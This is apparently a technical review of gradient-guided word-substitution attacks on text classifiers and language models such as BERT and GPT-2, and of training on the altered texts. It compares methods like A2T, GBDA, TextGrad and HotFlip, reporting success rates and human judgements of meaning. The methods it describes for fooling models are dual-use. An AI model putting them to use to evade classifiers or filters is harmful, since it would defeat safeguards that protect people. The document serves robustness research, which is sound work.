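Smaller shares of adversarial examples don't reliably help either. In *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning*, Turbal, Mazur and colleagues (2025) trained BERT on three datasets of biased text in turn, with and without 10% adversarial examples. After training on all three, the adversarial examples had lowered A2T's success rate from 33.1% to 26.4% on gender bias and from 29.7% to 28.2% on political bias, but raised it from 21.6% to 25.3% on hate speech. Too large a share can also leave a model with too few ordinary examples. *MixAT* found that models trained mostly on disguised harmful requests could become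 worse at resisting plain ones.

### What a control for the gradient would need

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the gradient, because SSMBA and back-translation also differ from A2T in how they write new text, and neither tests candidates on the model or keeps only the texts that fool it. A proper control would try replacing words in random order but keep A2T's synonyms, constraints, number of model runs, number of altered texts and training schedule. Another control could make random synonym swaps without testing them on the model, which would show how much the search contributes.

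Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020), in *Searching for a Search Method*, had already run the random-order comparison for attacks, though not for training. They kept the synonyms and constraints fixed and changed only the order in which words were replaced. The table shows success rates against BERT with counter-fitted synonyms, followed by the average number of model runs per successful attack.

| Dataset | Gradient order | Deletion order | Random order |
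| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yelp | 33.2% (55) | 33.7% (189) | 29.9% (61) |
| Short reviews | 19.8% (14) | 17.0% (29) | 17.6% (12) |
| SNLI | 18.8% (5) | 18.5% (22) | 18.3% (5) |

In A2T, gradient order beats random order by at most 3.3 points. With WordNet synonyms, the two were within a point of each other. With HowNet, gradient order was ahead by 5 to 8 points on the reviews but behind on SNLI, at 68.4% to 82.6%. Random order also needs about as few model runs. A2T therefore saves time over TextFooler mostly by no longer deleting each word in turn, and random order would have saved about as much.

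The order in which words are replaced could matter more in A2T's training than in these attacks, because A2T can reach its 10% limit before it gets to the important words. The attacks had no such limit, so they would eventually reach those words in any order.

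## Do the altered sentences keep their meaning and fluency?

Yoo and Qi suspected that masked-language-model swaps had lowered A2T's accuracy by changing the meaning of the training texts, but nobody read the texts to check. In studies where other researchers showed altered texts to readers, the share of texts with a wrong label ranged from almost none to more than half, depending largely on where the replacement words came from.

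### Why high-loss swaps tend to change the meaning

An altered sentence can have a high loss for two reasons. The right answer may be the same as before and the model gets it wrong, which makes the sentence a useful training example. Or the right answer may have changed and the model predicts the new one, but the old label is now wrong. A search for high loss finds both kinds of sentence.

Suppose one of ten possible replacements for a word reverses the sentence's meaning. A random choice picks it 10% of the time. If the model is accurate, that replacement will usually raise the loss more than the other nine, so a search for the highest loss might pick it 80% of the time. A few bad replacements therefore do much more harm in gradient-guided training than in random augmentation, and the problem grows as the model becomes more accurate.

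Methods such as A2T, which keep only the texts that make the model answer wrongly, strengthen this selection. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 altered texts have a changed meaning, and that the model changes its answer on 45 of them. Early in training, it also wrongly changes its answer on 190 (20%) of the other 950. The method then keeps 235 texts, and 19% of them have a wrong label. Later, the model is more robust and wrongly changes its answer on only about 48 (5%) of the 950. Almost half of the kept texts now have a wrong label, although the swaps are no worse than before.

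### What wrong labels cost

In a task with two labels, a copy with the wrong label pushes the model in the opposite direction to a correct one. If a share f of the copies have wrong labels, and these errors fall at random, the average push towards the right answer shrinks to:

```
(1 − f) − f = 1 − 2f
```

If 5% of the altered copies have wrong labels, 90% of the push toward the correct label remains. At 28% wrong labels, 44% remains, and at 50%, none does. Above 50%, the copies do more harm than good. Training on clean sentences as well reduces the effect of the wrong labels. If clean and altered sentences have equal weight, 28% wrong labels among the copies becomes 14% of all labels, which leaves 72% of the push.

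Longer training doesn't remove the damage. Suppose that "a bad film" occurs in 90 genuine negative reviews and in 30 altered copies that still have the label "positive". If nothing else distinguishes the copies from the genuine reviews, the loss is lowest when the model gives "negative" a probability of 0.75, so a model that fits this data perfectly will be underconfident.

Random errors do less harm than errors from gradient-guided swaps, which are concentrated on words such as "good" and "bad". The model learns to rely less on these words, which lowers clean accuracy but can raise measured robustness, as may have happened with A2T-MLM.

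### What gets past each safeguard

Most methods combine several safeguards. For each safeguard, the table below gives an altered phrase that shows its weakness. The examples for synonym lists, parts of speech and sentence similarity come from TextFooler's attacks on film reviews, collected in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020). The language-model example is a translation from *destroR* (Ahmed, Shareen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for Bangla sentiment classifiers. The last example comes from *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2021). Perplexity measures how unlikely a text is according to a language model.

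| Safeguard | Mostly excludes | Lets through | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Synonym list | Unrelated words and opposites | Synonyms for another sense of the word | A "surprisingly romantic ride" becomes a "surprisingly sappy motorbike" |
| Part-of-speech matching | Swaps that break the grammar | Any word of the same class, including opposites | A story "powerful enough" to grip becomes "pompous enough" |
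| Language-model candidates | Words that don't fit the context | Words that fit but mean something else | Young Bangladeshis studying "abroad" are now studying "here" |
| Sentence-similarity threshold | Swaps that change much of the sentence | Small words that reverse a judgement | "Hardly memorable" becomes "just memorable" |
| Perplexity penalty | Nonsense and broken words | Fluent false statements | EU "accession talks with Turkey" become "accession talks with Barcelona" |

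A similarity threshold misses the change to "just memorable" because the encoder turns the whole sentence into one vector, and changing a single small word may hardly move that vector. The classifier rated the original review negative with 83.9% confidence and the altered one positive with 99.8%. The positive rating is arguably right for the new wording. Ahmed and colleagues warn that their encoder, LaBSE, can overrate similarity for very short texts.

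When a method combines two safeguards, each can catch some errors that the other misses. A language-model check would probably rule out "motorbike", and a synonym list would rule out "here" as a replacement for "abroad". *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019) combines the two. It starts from a list of similar words and keeps a word only if the log probability of the surrounding text falls by no more than 5, so the new wording can be at most about 148 times less likely than the old. Like FGPM, it draws up every list from the original sentence.

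### What readers made of the altered texts

Morris and colleagues tested two synonym attacks, TextFooler against BERT and a genetic search against an LSTM. For each combination of attack and dataset, ten crowd workers judged each of 100 successful attacks. The workers saw the original and altered texts side by side and rated their agreement that the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler averaged 3.28 and the genetic search 2.70, both well below the standard of 4 that the researchers had set.

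The wording of the question matters because people asked how similar two texts are tend to give high ratings when the texts share most of their words, even if the meaning differs. The judgements were also noisy, as only about five of the ten workers typically chose the most common answer.

Fluency suffered too. A grammar checker found more errors in the altered text than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's examples and 32% of the genetic search's. Workers who judged whether short film reviews were real or computer-altered were right 69.2% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

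For a larger survey in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) recruited 378 people to read film and business reviews of up to 50 words, some original and some altered by one of nine attacks. Readers judged each text positive or negative without seeing its other version. Their judgments matched the dataset's label for 88.78% of the originals but only 71.86% of the altered texts.

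The 28.14% of altered texts that readers labelled differently is too high an estimate of the wrong labels, because they also disagreed with the dataset on 11.22% of the originals. If they misjudged altered texts equally often, about 22% of the altered texts had really changed sides:

```
0.1122 + f · (1 − 2 · 0.1122) = 0.2814,   so f ≈ 0.22
```

The average hides large differences between attacks, which mostly follow the source of the replacement words.

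| Source of replacement words | Attack | Readers gave the original label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neighbouring word vectors | IGA (genetic search) | 87.5% |
| Neighbouring word vectors | Kuleshov (greedy search) | 86.8% |
| Neighbouring word vectors | TextFooler | 85.9% |
| Neighbouring word vectors | FGA (genetic search) | 84.2% |
| WordNet | PWWS | 74.8% |
| HowNet | Particle swarm | 63.5% |
| Masked language model | BERT-Attack | 71.1% |
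| Masked language model | BAE | 55.4% |
| Masked language model | CLARE | 55.4% |

Sentences altered by the four attacks that use word vectors are statistically indistinguishable from unaltered ones. For BAE and CLARE, readers agreed with the original label only slightly more often than chance. This supports Yoo and Qi's explanation of why A2T-MLM lost accuracy while A2T did not. It also favours counter-fitted lists over dictionaries, although the attacks differ in other ways that could affect the results.

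The number of changed words had no measurable effect on whether readers kept the label, so A2T's 10% limit on changed words probably does little to prevent wrong labels. Changing one word can reverse a review's meaning. The limit may still help fluency, because readers found texts with more changes less clear and more suspicious. Overall, they judged 60.33% of the altered texts to be computer-altered, compared with 21.43% of the originals.

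The two studies report different results for TextFooler because they measured different things. A sentence that calls a film a "sappy motorbike" has lost its original meaning, but a reader can still guess whether the reviewer liked the film. That is enough for sentiment classification, where only the label has to stay the same, but in translation or question answering almost any change of meaning can make the original translation or answer wrong.

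None of the nine attacks chose words by gradient. Dyrmishi and colleagues left out HotFlip because it didn't work with recent BERT models. The Bangla benchmark by Ahmed and colleagues also included no gradient-based attacks, and it used no human raters.

### Stricter thresholds leave few examples

Morris and colleagues then looked for similarity thresholds that readers would accept. They had workers rate pairs of words at different cosine similarities in the counter-fitted space, and set the minimum at 0.9. With that minimum, they generated new attacks at several levels of sentence similarity, and found that readers on average agreed the meaning was intact at 0.98. They added both thresholds and a grammar checker to TextFooler.

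| Dataset | Meaning score, before → after | Attack success rate on BERT, before → after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| IMDB | 3.41 → 4.06 | 85.0% → 13.9% |
| Yelp | 3.05 → 3.94 | 93.2% → 5.3% |
| Short film reviews | 3.37 → 4.18 | 86.6% → 10.6% |

Most of the attack's apparent strength came from swaps that readers would not accept. The word threshold lowers its success rate the most. Without it, the rate on these three datasets rises to between 53% and 87%, compared with 23% to 45% without the sentence threshold and 6% to 15% without the grammar checker. In HotFlip's word-level trial, strict rules similarly limited successful attacks to only 2% of sentences.

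FGPM and A2T require minimum similarities of only 0.875 and 0.8, so both accept words that fall short of this standard. Readers would probably object to some of these substitutions, although the survey by Dyrmishi and colleagues suggests that sentiment labels usually remain correct even under looser limits.

Strict limits also leave few examples to train on. From 9,595 short film reviews, TextFooler produced 7,382 successful examples under its original rules and only 825 under the strict ones. Morris and colleagues trained BERT five times with each set added to the training data. Clean accuracy fell slightly with the original set and rose slightly with the strict one. Neither set made BERT significantly more robust. Robustness varied so much between runs that Morris and colleagues think an earlier reported gain may have come from a single lucky run.

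This experiment doesn't show that meaning-preserving examples are useless. Morris and colleagues generated them only once, against a finished model, and the strict set was one-ninth the size of the loose one. A fair comparison would use equal numbers of strict and loose examples and generate new ones during training.

### Weighing lost meaning in translation

A bad translation of an altered sentence proves nothing if the sentence itself has changed its meaning. Michel, Li and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, therefore measure the damage on both sides:

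```
output damage = (score before − score after) / score before     (0 if the score did not fall)
success       = similarity of original and altered source + output damage
```

Both terms run from 0 to 1, and the scores compare the model's translation with a human one. An attack succeeds if the sum exceeds 1, meaning the translation's score fell by a larger fraction than the source's similarity did. In one French sentence with three misspelled words, the source similarity was 0.81 and the translation lost 84% of its score. The sum is 1.65, so the attack clearly succeeded. In another sentence, misspellings lowered the similarity to 0.54 but the translation did not get worse, so the attack failed.

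To measure similarity, they chose chrF, which counts the character sequences that two texts share. Its correlation with human ratings of similarity in meaning, on a scale from 0 to 5, was 0.59 for French source sentences and 0.50 for English translations. The correlations for BLEU were lower, at 0.42 and 0.36.

They used the first-order score to replace three words per sentence under different rules. The results below are for French-to-English translation with a word-level LSTM. The examples replace the first word of "Pourquoi faire cela ?" ("Why do this?").

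| Permitted replacements | Example | Source similarity | Output damage | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any word | "construisant" (building) | 0.743 | 0.256 | 0.999 |
| Ten nearest neighbours in the model's embeddings | "interrogez" (interrogate) | 0.776 | 0.152 | 0.928 |
| Misspellings with swapped letters | "Puorquoi" | 0.866 | 0.236 | 1.102 |

Only letter swaps consistently exceeded 1 across languages and models. The unrestricted attack did the most damage to the translation, but it damaged the source just as much. Burnyshev, Kostenok and Zaytsev later reported a similar result in *Machine Translation Models Stand Strong in the Face of Adversarial Attacks* (2023), where the output changes in proportion to the input.

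The sum depends on a similarity measure, chrF, that favours misspellings over synonyms, because a misspelled word shares most of its characters with the original and a synonym may share none. METEOR, which can recognise some synonyms, rated the nearest-neighbour swaps as closer to the source than the misspellings in Czech and German, but not in French. chrF would also fall very little if a swap changed "no" to "varying" in a long sentence, even though the meaning would change.

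For the training experiment, Michel and colleagues altered sentences with unrestricted swaps and misspellings, but not nearest neighbours. They trained either on altered sentences alone or on clean and altered sentences with equal weight. The table shows the French-English results. Clean quality is the chrF score out of 100, and the last column gives the share of the chrF score the model loses under a misspelling attack.

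| Training | Clean quality | Damage from misspellings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 55.67 | 23.6% |
| Unrestricted swaps only | 53.39 | 25.7% |
| Misspellings only | 55.60 | 15.7% |
| Clean text and unrestricted swaps | 55.55 | 24.9% |
| Clean text and misspellings | 55.88 | 16.1% |

Training only on unrestricted swaps lowered translation quality on clean text by 2.3 points, and by about 3 points for Czech and German. Michel and colleagues attribute this to altered sentences that no longer match their original translations. Adding clean text to the training data removed almost all of the loss, as one would expect, since it reduces the share of mismatched pairs.

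The gain in robustness is weaker evidence about whether the altered sentences keep their meaning. The test used the same kind of misspelling as the training, and a word-level model replaces every misspelled word with the same "unknown" token. The model may mostly have learned to translate sentences with missing words. The experiment doesn't show what would happen if the substitutes were real words that kept the meaning.

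### GBDA: fluency as part of the search

The safeguards so far mostly filter words before or after the gradient scores them. Another approach includes fluency in the quantity the search minimises. An early version, *Generating Fluent Adversarial Examples for Natural Languages* (2020), sampled likely sentences and preselected candidate words using the cosine between the gradient and the change in embedding each substitution would cause.

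Guo and colleagues went further with GBDA, the Gradient-based Distributional Attack. It doesn't pick a word at each position but keeps a probability for every word in the vocabulary. The model reads a weighted average of the embeddings. If a position is 70% "good" and 30% "decent", for example, its input is:

```
0.7 · e(good) + 0.3 · e(decent)
```

The probabilities can change by tiny amounts, so gradient descent can adjust them over many steps. This avoids the single long jump that makes the first-order score unreliable. GBDA draws the weights with Gumbel-softmax, the smooth approximation that Masked Adversarial Generation also uses, which keeps the mixtures close to single words. It minimises the sum of an attack loss, which falls as the classifier moves towards a wrong answer, and two penalties:

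```
total = attack loss
      + λ1 · (negative log probability of the text under a language model)
      + λ2 · (1 − BERTScore)
```

GBDA's first penalty is the perplexity term. BERTScore measures how well the words of two texts match in meaning, using vectors that depend on context. After 100 steps, GBDA draws real sentences from the probabilities until one fools the classifier. The attack cut BERT's accuracy on AG's News from 95.1% to 2.5%.

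Without the perplexity term, the altered articles contained fragments such as "Thecom Commission". Adding the term produced real words but did not stop "Turkey" from becoming "Barcelona". The BERTScore penalty should discourage such swaps, but the search still accepts a swap if it lowers the attack loss by more than it raises the penalties.

Some of the published successes may not be model errors. In one example, a guideline limits pesticide levels to published values "where available", and a second sentence says there is "no assigned value". The correct answer is that the two contradict each other. After GBDA changed "no" to "varying", the classifier answered that the second sentence follows from the guideline. A careful reader might not agree that it follows, but would no longer see a contradiction.

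Guo and colleagues did not train on their examples. Altering the 120,000 training articles of AG's News once, at 20 seconds each, would take almost four weeks. GBDA is still used as an attack, and *SPARTA* (2025) adapts it as a baseline attack on models that locate objects in images from a written description.

### TextGrad: choosing positions and words together

Hou, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *TEXTGRAD*, made the search cheaper by restricting it to candidates from a masked language model. TextGrad keeps two sets of probabilities, one for whether to change each position and one for which candidate to use there. Each step works as follows:

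1. Draw 20 altered sentences at random from the current probabilities.
2. Run the classifier on these real sentences and compute the gradient of the loss for each.
3. Average the gradients and use them to adjust both sets of probabilities.
4. Correct the probabilities so that the candidates at each position add up to 1 and the expected number of changes stays within the limit, 25% of the words.

TextGrad's loss has an attack term and a fluency term. The attack term is the gap between the classifier's score for its original answer and its highest score for any other answer. It drops to zero once the answer changes, leaving only the fluency term to minimize. The fluency term adds up how much less likely each new word is than the one it replaces, according to the masked language model. At the end, TextGrad draws 20 sentences and keeps the successful one with the lowest perplexity.

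On short film reviews, TextGrad fooled BERT 93.5% of the time and took 3.65 seconds per text, while GBDA succeeded 85.7% of the time and took 11.44 seconds. A word-level HotFlip attack with the same kind of candidates succeeded only 56.1% of the time, so repeated optimisation finds many successful combinations of substitutions that a first-order search misses. TextGrad's texts also had the lowest perplexity of the attacks tested on BERT, but Hou and colleagues did not report how fluent the original reviews were by the same measure.

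Training used only five steps per text. The table gives BERT's accuracy on short film reviews, both clean and under attack. AdvGLUE is a fixed collection of adversarial texts.

| Training | Clean | TextGrad | TextFooler | BERT-Attack | BAE | AdvGLUE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 93.1% | 6.0% | 16.0% | 12.6% | 12.5% | 30.6% |
| Embedding noise | 92.3% | 10.2% | 23.7% | 12.5% | 15.5% | 36.8% |
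| TextFooler examples | 88.2% | 16.0% | 49.7% | 20.8% | 19.8% | 54.9% |
| TextGrad examples | 80.4% | 50.6% | 33.9% | 27.6% | 41.1% | 53.5% |

Training on TextGrad's examples gave the best protection against BERT-Attack and BAE, two attacks that neither kind of word-swap training had used. But it nearly tripled BERT's error rate on clean text, from 6.9% to 19.6%. A variant with an objective designed to balance accuracy and robustness lowered that rate only slightly, to 18.5%.

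Wrong labels are a likely cause. Hou and colleagues took 100 reviews that both TextGrad and BAE had attacked successfully, and asked four people to judge the sentiment of the altered versions. The judges gave the original label to only 43.5% of TextGrad's texts and 39.75% of BAE's. Guessing between the two labels would score 50%, so the attacks reversed the sentiment more often than they kept it. TextGrad's attacks did so even though it had excluded antonyms listed in WordNet.

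If 56.5% of the training copies had wrong labels, 1 − 2f would be −0.13, and the model would on balance learn the wrong sentiment from them. The share in training could be lower, because the readers saw only successful attacks from a longer search against an ordinary BERT. The readers also didn't judge any originals for comparison. Even so, these results put the robustness scores in doubt, because a person who read the altered reviews correctly would have been marked wrong on more than half of them. Part of BERT's improvement may therefore come from learning to ignore words that matter to the sentiment.

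### Changing the meaning on purpose

A swap that changes the meaning can make a good training example if the label changes with it. *OutFlip* (Choi, Shin and colleagues, 2021) applies this idea to dialogue systems, which have to recognise what a user wants and reject requests they don't support. Examples of unsupported requests take a lot of work to collect, so OutFlip makes them from supported ones by running HotFlip in reverse.

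The method masks each word in turn to find the one that contributes most to the classifier's answer. It continues only if that word is one of the five most common key words for the request type, which guards against changing an unimportant word. It then takes the 1% of the vocabulary with the lowest first-order scores and removes every word whose cosine similarity to the original is above 0.3. It replaces the original with a random word from those left, and keeps the new sentence if the classifier's answer stays the same.

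OutFlip might change "play the new album" to "bake the new album", which the classifier still treats as a request for music. OutFlip then labels the new sentence "unsupported". It requires the new word to have low similarity to the original so that the old label no longer applies, whereas HotFlip required high similarity to preserve the label.

Choi and colleagues trained classifiers on some request types and tested them on all types, treating those left out of training as unsupported requests. The scores below are for an LSTM with the strongest of three existing methods for detecting unsupported requests. They are F1 scores, which combine missed cases and false alarms, averaged over the request types.

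| Dataset | Share of types known | Without OutFlip | With OutFlip |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SNIPS (English) | 25% | 69.5 | 80.9 |
| SNIPS (English) | 75% | 87.5 | 88.8 |
| Kakao (Korean) | 25% | 76.3 | 82.2 |
| Kakao (Korean) | 75% | 89.4 | 85.4 |

The method helps most when the classifier knows few request types. On the Korean dataset, when most types were known, it lowered the score of every system that Choi and colleagues tested. They point to the Korean word vectors, which had only 51% accuracy on word analogies, compared with 83% for the English ones. With poor vectors, a low similarity is weak evidence that two words differ in meaning, and some of the "unsupported" sentences may still have been valid requests.

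Swaps that change a sentence's meaning can also reveal a model whose predictions don't change when they should. *Balanced Adversarial Training* (2022) calls an altered input obstinate if its right answer has changed but the model's prediction has not. It creates such inputs by replacing one word with its antonym. It describes a trade-off between this failure and the opposite one, where a harmless swap changes the prediction, because a model that learns to ignore harmless swaps may also ignore important ones. The paper acknowledges that an antonym doesn't always change the right answer.

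GradObstinate, which Yimu Wang, Peng Shi and Hongyang Zhang proposed in 2023, uses gradients to search for obstinate examples, so it doesn't depend on a list of antonyms and can find a wider range of substitutions. Many of these also worked on models not used in the search, including ChatGPT. Unlike most substitutions, they have to change the right answer rather than preserve it. A synonym also leaves the prediction unchanged, so an unchanged prediction is a mistake only if the new word has changed the right answer.

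## Gradient-chosen swaps against random and synonym swaps

Random and synonym swaps need no search, and they reverse a sentence's meaning less often than gradient-chosen swaps, which are selected for high loss. Gradient-chosen swaps are therefore worth using only if training on them produces clearly better models. Few experiments have tested this directly. Others measure how much the swaps degrade an already trained model's performance, which doesn't show whether training on them helps.

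### What the cheap methods achieve

The best-known low-compute method is Easy Data Augmentation, which Wei and Zou (2019) introduced in *EDA*. It makes each altered copy with one of four operations, picked at random: replacing words with WordNet synonyms, inserting synonyms of random words at random places, exchanging the positions of two words, or deleting words. In most settings it changes about 10% of a sentence, and it never runs a model.

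The table gives accuracy averaged over five classification tasks and two small networks, one recurrent and one convolutional.

| Training examples | Without EDA | With EDA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 500 | 76.9% | 79.9% |
| 2,000 | 84.6% | 85.4% |
| 5,000 | 86.9% | 87.8% |
| All | 87.8% | 88.6% |

The gain shrank from 3.0 points with 500 examples to 0.8 with all the data. Wei and Zou expected little benefit for pretrained models such as BERT, because another study had found almost none for ULMFiT, an earlier pretrained model. Synonym replacement helped when it changed few words and hurt when it changed many.

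To check the labels, they fed altered test sentences to a recurrent network and found that its internal vectors for these sentences stayed close to those for the originals. This is weak evidence, since the vectors can stay close even when any reader would notice the change.

The benefit may not come from the new words. Karimi, Rossi and Prati (2021), in *AEDA*, inserted only punctuation marks at random and got better results than EDA on all five of their datasets.

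Replacement words that fit the context have not done much better. Wei and Zou cite a 2018 method that took its replacements from a language model and gained 0.5% on average across five datasets. Chen and colleagues later compared several methods on BERT, with only ten labelled examples per class. The last column shows on how many of the 11 datasets each method beat training without augmentation.

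| Augmentation | AG's News | 20 Newsgroups | Yahoo Answers | Film-review sentences | Datasets improved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 78.8% | 65.2% | 56.6% | 60.5% | – |
| Synonyms | 79.4% | 66.1% | 56.0% | 62.1% | 4 |
| Language-model words | 76.8% | 60.0% | 56.2% | 62.8% | 2 |
| Random words in place of uninformative ones | 79.7% | 67.5% | 59.3% | 61.8% | 7 |
| Embedding noise | 78.2% | 65.5% | 53.8% | 53.3% | 1 |

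Each figure averages only three runs, and many of the 95% confidence intervals extend 5 points or more either way, so most of the differences are weak evidence. Still, the method with the most improvements does almost the opposite of a gradient search: it replaces the words that are least informative about the topic, while a gradient search favours words with a large effect on the loss. Embedding noise, the only one of the four methods that uses a gradient, improved results on only one dataset. The gradients of a model trained on so few examples may not be very informative.

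These results concern accuracy on ordinary text. Random copies seem less suited to defending against attacks, because a few copies cover very little of what an attacker could write. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019) calls data augmentation insufficient when a text has very many permitted versions. Under a word-substitution attack, its normally trained models classified only 8% of IMDB reviews and 41% of SNLI sentence pairs correctly. Training on an upper bound on the loss over all permitted substitutions raised both figures to 75%. This method also does not choose individual swaps by gradient.

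### Random words at the same positions

In September 2026, Chan and colleagues published an unusually well-matched comparison of how much damage gradient-chosen and random words do. They used six language models and 300 passages from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia text. In each passage, they randomly picked 5% or 30% of the token positions. At each position, they used the gradient to shortlist 50 tokens, measured the loss for each, and swapped in the one with the highest loss if it raised the loss.

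They then built a control passage from the original by replacing each token that the gradient method had changed with one drawn uniformly from the vocabulary.

The table shows the negative log-likelihood, which is the average loss per token.

| Model | Gradient, 5% | Random, 5% | Gradient, 30% | Random, 30% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 | 5.38 | 4.81 | 11.03 | 8.52 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 5.07 | 4.54 | 9.87 | 8.41 |
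| GPT-2 Large | 5.03 | 4.38 | 10.68 | 8.35 |
| GPT-2 XL | 4.89 | 4.29 | 10.34 | 8.29 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 4.81 | 4.22 | 10.09 | 8.87 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 4.48 | 3.92 | 9.80 | 8.61 |

The gradient method raised the loss more in every case, and with 300 passages the gaps are far too large to be chance. At 30%, it raised GPT-2's loss by 7.11, from 3.92 on clean text to 11.03, which is worse than the loss of about 10.8 that GPT-2 would get by guessing uniformly among its 50,257 tokens. But random words alone raised the loss by 4.60, or 65% as much. At 5%, random words raised it 61% as much as the gradient method did.

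The effect on the text the models generated was smaller. Chan and colleagues used edit distance to measure the share of GPT-2's output that changed. At 30%, the share was 0.64 after gradient-chosen swaps and 0.57 after random ones.

Replacing words with WordNet synonyms raised GPT-2's loss to 4.21 at 5% and 5.43 at 30%. These figures are not comparable with the others, because the positions were chosen separately for the synonym test, which replaced whole words instead of tokens. A good synonym should also produce a low loss. Comparing the two methods would require using the gradient to choose from the same synonyms.

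Chan and colleagues measured a different loss from the one that usually matters in training. They scored each model on the altered text itself, so an odd token raised the loss both because it was hard to predict and because it disturbed later predictions. When training keeps the original text as the target, the model never has to predict the odd token, so the 2026 figures probably overstate how much harder either kind of swap would make a training example.

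### Most of the advantage comes from measuring

A second test varied the length of the shortlist for GPT-2, with 30% of positions open to change. With a shortlist of one, the method could use only the token with the best gradient score, and the loss was 8.91. With a shortlist of 100, the loss was 11.65. Each extra token up to a shortlist of five raised the loss by about 0.22, while each one between 50 and 100 raised it by about 0.01.

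The gradient's top choice is therefore only 0.39 worse for the model than a random token, which gave 8.52. The full method beat random by 2.51, and about 85% of that lead appeared only after Chan and colleagues measured the true loss of further candidates.

This comparison may slightly disadvantage gradient-chosen swaps. The method rejects a token that doesn't raise the loss, and it probably rejects more often when it has only one candidate. The 8.91 figure may therefore come from fewer changed positions than the figure for random tokens.

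The experiment has no control that picks the most damaging of 50 random tokens. Measuring many options and keeping the worst would do more damage than a single draw even if the gradient carried no information. If the effects of random tokens followed a normal distribution, the worst of 50 would on average lie about 2.2 standard deviations above the mean. Without this control, the results can't show how much of the lead comes from the gradient rather than from the 50 measurements.

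Measuring the loss may be especially useful here because the measured loss includes how surprising the new token is after the words before it. The gradient at that position reflects only how the new embedding affects later predictions.

Chan and colleagues studied damage to finished models and trained nothing on the altered passages.

### Why harder examples can train a worse model

Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Robustness of Language Models from a Geometry-aware Perspective*, showed that training on hard examples can make a model worse than guessing. They replaced words in sentences from SST-2, a labelled set drawn from film reviews, until a classifier gave the wrong answer. They then trained a new model on the altered sentences alone, with the original labels. It learned almost all of them, but labelled only about 15% of unaltered test sentences correctly, compared with the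 50% expected from guessing.

They then undid the last replacement in each sentence and trained again. Accuracy on clean sentences was about 93%, the same as after ordinary training.

Suppose an attack changes "a truly good film" to "a really good film" and then to "a really decent film", which the classifier classifies as negative. The final version still has the label "positive". A model trained only on such sentences can learn to associate features the classifier treats as negative with the positive label, and vice versa, which would explain a score below chance. Zhu and colleagues call the last version that the classifier still classified correctly, here "a really good film", a friendly adversarial example.

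The recovery to 93% is less surprising given that undoing the last replacement sometimes restores the original sentence. SST-2 sentences average 17 words, and the attacks in the later tests could change at most 15% of the words in a sentence, typically two. If the training copies had a similar limit, many friendly examples would be identical to the clean text or differ from it by one word.

A more realistic test added the copies to the clean training data, with and without embedding noise. Each cell gives BERT's accuracy on clean sentences, then its accuracy under TextBugger, an attack that edits words and characters.

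| Added copies | No noise | One-step noise | 30-step noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 92.4% / 38.5% | 92.5% / 39.6% | 93.4% / 47.4% |
| Fully altered | 92.2% / 42.0% | 91.3% / 42.7% | 90.9% / 51.5% |
| Friendly | 92.7% / 44.4% | 92.8% / 49.0% | 92.7% / 53.8% |

Clean text prevents the collapse, as it did in the translation experiments by Michel and colleagues. The friendly copies are built to be easier than the fully altered ones, yet they gave better results on both measures in all three columns. The evaluation set has only 872 sentences, so the 2.4-point gap under attack without noise could be chance. The 6.3-point gap with one-step noise is less likely to be. The finding concerns how hard the copies should be, and would apply whether a gradient or another search picked the words.

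Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) reported a similar loss of clean accuracy in *TextAttack*, which introduces a software library for attacks and augmentation. They trained an LSTM on 3,000 film-review sentences and replaced the training set with TextFooler's altered versions, regenerating them periodically. Accuracy under TextFooler rose from 2.2% to 29.6%, but clean accuracy fell from 77.3% to 61.9%. Under a word-level HotFlip attack, this model was less accurate than the ordinary one (55.8% against 64.6%) because it made so many mistakes before the attack began.

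### Training on random and gradient-chosen edits

HotFlip's comparison used random character changes, and the random baseline closest to AdvGen drew on different words than AdvGen did. Two later studies came closer to a matched test by allowing the same edits in both random and gradient-chosen training.

Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, trained small convolutional networks. They allowed up to three synonym swaps per sentence for word-level models, with synonyms from a paraphrase database, and neighbouring-key typos for character-level models. One version of the training picked a permitted alteration at random, and the other used HotFlip's search. Both versions weighted the clean and altered sentences equally.

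Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2020), in *Robustness to Programmable String Transformations via Augmented Abstract Training*, made the same comparison for nine combinations of edits. Their word-level edits included swapping synonyms, deleting words such as "the", and duplicating words.

Both groups ran their models on every permitted version of each test text and counted the text as correct only if the model was right every time. This takes up to 5,136 runs per sentence for three synonym swaps and up to 1.4 million for three typing errors. It avoids a problem in most of the earlier comparisons, where the test attack resembled the training method. Each row for Zhang and colleagues averages three combinations of edits.

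| Experiment | Ordinary training | Random edits | Gradient-chosen edits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Huang and colleagues, words, film reviews | 69.8% | 71.6% | 74.6% |
| Zhang and colleagues, words, film reviews | 51.6% | 54.0% | 58.4% |
| Huang and colleagues, characters, film reviews | 10.3% | 13.7% | 25.8% |
| Zhang and colleagues, characters, film reviews | 24.4% | 30.4% | 35.4% |
| Huang and colleagues, characters, AG's News | 65.1% | 72.0% | 81.6% |
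| Zhang and colleagues, characters, AG's News | 60.5% | 69.1% | 83.4% |

Gradient-chosen edits gave a more robust model than random edits in all six rows, by 3.0 and 4.5 points for word edits and by 5 to 14 points for character edits. Random edits did better in only one of the nine combinations behind the averages, by 33.8% to 33.4%. The lead may be smaller for words because fewer word edits are permitted, which gives random draws a better chance of including the harmful ones.

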